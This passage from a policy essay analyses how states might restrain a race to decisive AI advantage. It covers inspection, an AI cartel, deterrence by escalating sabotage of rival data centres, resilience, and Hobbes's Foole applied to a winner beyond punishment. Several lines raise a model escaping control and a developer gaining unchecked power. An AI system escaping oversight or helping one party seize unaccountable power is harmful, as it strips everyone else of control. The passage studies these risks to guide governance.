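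The announcement mentions no penalty for a country or developer that ignores the guardrails, and it sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how fast developers may improve it. Negotiators could still add penalties to the compact, but the current proposal would mostly make informal sanctions more effective while the racers still fear them.

Inspectors also need standards based on safety methods that work, or an honest developer could pass every inspection and still lose control of its AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

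Rival states have a harder problem, which Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that inspectors can watch, but civilian and military AI are often the same technology. An inspector who could check for military uses would therefore also see a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

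One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be verifiably distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. This could help with weapons, but a decisive advantage might come from an ordinary civilian model that is very good at AI research. Exclusion from markets is also an informal sanction, and whoever gained a decisive advantage might not need those markets.

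### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States could instead agree, openly or tacitly, to wreck any project that comes too close to winning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could begin by secretly sabotaging the training of the rival's models. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to attacking targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks's example of a line no state should cross is having thousands of AIs do AI research without people.

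The threat is to strike before anyone wins, because a winner could no longer be punished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites two precedents, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It concludes that a balance would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Abecassis adds that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

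He also expects sabotage to only delay a project, because developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

In the captains' game, sabotage that may stop a cheater deters him more than sabotage that only delays him. Without sabotage, a captain with an even chance of winning a prize that replaces all his later whaling will cheat if the prize is worth more than 46. If sabotage halves his chance, the prize must be worth more than 81. If it only delays the result by two seasons, during which nobody trusts him, a prize worth more than 54 is enough.

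Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state gains little by obeying the threat, because it would give up the same project that it would, at worst, lose by defying it. To change that, the threat would have to include losses beyond the project, which would bring the two states closer to war. Mazarr, who worked on this critique, also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He fears that the two would watch each other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

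Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the danger of war comes from the race itself. States will want to sabotage a rival on the verge of dominance whether or not the policy has a name, so it is safer to discuss the limits beforehand. They argue that data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that an attacker can do a lot of damage without destroying them all. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money on defence that it could have spent on research.

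They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. The comparison only partly holds, because everyone can see when a power grid fails, while a state might learn only afterwards that its rival had automated AI research.

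Much of the disagreement is about time. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond. He would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which is easier to monitor. That would delay the end of the race, but also some of the benefits of AI.

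### Keeping the losers able to retaliate

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep roughly level and make their societies harder to disrupt. He points out that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, whereas MAIM relies on attacking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without trying to win or slow the race.

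This kind of resilience makes the prize less secure, because the loser can still do serious harm. It requires the loser to protect the right things in time, without knowing what the winner's AI will be able to do. It does little about a model that escapes everyone's control.

It also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. Mazarr wants countries to hide, scatter and defend their AI facilities, while Hendrycks and Khoja want the facilities to remain visible and vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the leading projects became very hard to sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack. A country that wants to be safe from both the loser's revenge and the winner's dominance would probably do best to protect its power grid, hospitals and military communications before its AI laboratories. That would make the country harder to conquer without making its own bid for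 dominance harder to stop.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

The oldest remedy is a single authority with the sole right to build dangerous AI or decide who else may. If it is strong enough, it can punish anyone who cheats and leave nobody to race against. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* argues that most people in Hobbes's account would keep the peace if they were sure that others would, as in a stag hunt. On this view, the authority's main job is to give them that assurance, which requires punishing everyone who cheats.

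Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole make the best case for cheating. The Foole asks why anyone should keep a covenant when he would gain more by breaking it, especially if the gain would let him disregard "not only the dispraise, and revilings, but also the power of other men". His example is a man who gets a kingdom by treachery. A decisive AI advantage would also let its holder disregard the power of others.

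Hobbes answers only for cases in which the other side has already kept its promise or some power can force it to. A racer that stopped in return for a share of the prize would have kept its promise, so the question is whether the winner has reason to pay. Hobbes makes three points:

- A person should judge an action by what he can expect from it beforehand. If it will probably destroy him, it was unreasonable even if he gets lucky.
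- Nobody can survive alone in a state of war. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can stay among them only as long as they fail to notice, and he cannot count on that.
- A man who takes a throne by rebellion teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

These are good reasons if the kingdom is insecure. Two chapters earlier in *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. This applies to a king too, because he has to sleep and his guards can change sides.

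If the prize is secure, the point about rebellion fails because nobody can copy the winner. The developer also no longer needs allies once AI can do their work. Until then, it still needs staff, chip suppliers and a government that tolerates it, and all of them could abandon it if they knew what it planned. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, distinguishes an overt Fool, who announces that he will cheat when it suits him, from a covert one, who keeps quiet. Hobbes's warning works much better against the overt Fool, and inspection could help by exposing covert ones.

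Whether the Foole should break faith then depends on his odds of success. Suppose keeping faith is worth 30 and a secure prize is worth 1,000. If failure leaves him with nothing, he gains by trying for the prize whenever his chance is above 3%. If failure costs him 1,000, his chance must be above about 52%. Robson quotes a similar objection by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, that cheating is reasonable if the gain is large enough and the chance of discovery and punishment small enough. The lecture notes *Philosophy 433* suggest that Hobbes's argument does not depend on keeping faith always being in a person's interest.

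Robson tries to defend Hobbes's reply by adding that cheats feel guilt and may come to take a bleak view of other people. But he sets aside the case of a man with three months to live who can cheat undetected, and concedes that this man seems justified from a selfish point of view. The winner of a secure prize may live for decades, but he too has no later punishment to fear. Hobbes's reply should therefore give a racer that doubts it can win safely a reason to hold back, but it gives none to a selfish racer that is confident of a secure win.

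### The authority's own last round

An authority created to control dangerous AI would itself be a prize to compete for. If everyone knows that it will start work on a certain date and then be too strong to challenge, the contest to lead it has a last round. Participants would have reason to bribe, deceive or attack one another before that date. Hobbes wants people to choose a sovereign by majority vote and says the minority must then obey. This helps little when two states of similar strength disagree, because neither can outvote the other.

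Whoever wins faces no later sanction. Hobbes accepts this in *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*. The subjects make their covenant with one another, and the sovereign promises them nothing, so he cannot break a promise to them and they may never justly punish him. A critic could object that this sovereign is himself a secure Foole, the danger he was appointed to remove.

Hobbes thinks the worst that any government does to its people is barely noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. In the online essay from August 2026 that calls the race a stag hunt, each side expects −180 if both build with a 20% chance of ruin, and 0 if neither builds. Suppose an authority would stop both sides but has a 30% chance of becoming a tyranny, with a payoff of −500 for each. The expected result is −150, slightly better than the race. If the tyranny were permanent and as bad as ruin, the expected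 result would be −270, which is worse than the race. Hobbes's comparison therefore depends on tyranny being much milder than war, which is harder to assume if the tyrant's AI could prevent any future revolt.

In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, Hobbes argues that a monarch has good reason to treat subjects well, because no king can be rich or safe if his people are poor, despised or too weak to fight. That incentive restrains a ruler who needs taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler whose AI did the work and the fighting would need neither, so a decisive AI advantage would remove the incentive Hobbes relies on most.

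He also deals with the ruler's death, which would otherwise be a last round for the whole country. The sovereign names a successor, which gives the state an "artificial eternity of life". An heir can give an ageing ruler a reason to leave the country in good order, as a diamond dealer's children give him a reason to pay his debts. But the heir inherits the ruler's immunity, so succession protects the subjects from a war over the throne but not from abuse by the new ruler.

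An alternative is an authority strong enough to stop any one member but too weak to defy them all. Suppose five states each have a strength of 10 and the authority has 25. It can defeat any two of them, but three together could stop it. Hobbes called the idea of a king who is greater than each of his subjects but less than all of them together absurd, because he thought that subjects could act as one body only through their sovereign. He added that anyone else who can limit the king is the real sovereign.

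Independent states can form alliances without a sovereign, so his objection is less convincing for them than for a crowd of individuals. He is right, though, that the arrangement depends on at least three members acting together when it matters, and the authority could try to buy one of them off. The authority would also have to stay at roughly the same strength. If it runs the most capable AI, its members need a way to stop that AI from making the authority stronger than all of them. They could, for example, keep its computers in several countries and require most of those countries to agree before it trains a new model.

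| Failure | Remedies that address it |
|---|---|
| Cheating brings more than good standing is worth | Sharing the prize, smaller steps, bonds, legal penalties |
| The racers can see the end coming | Bonds that a cheat loses before the end, limits on chips and computing power that put the end off |
| Nobody can tell who is cheating | Inspection, prompt reporting of incidents |
| Each racer fears that the other will cheat first | Inspection that detects cheating quickly, a joint project, an authority that punishes every cheat |
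| The winner would be beyond punishment | Sabotage before anyone wins, resilience that lets the losers retaliate, an authority set up before anyone is far ahead |
| The authority would be beyond punishment | Members that together remain stronger than the authority, shared control of its computers |
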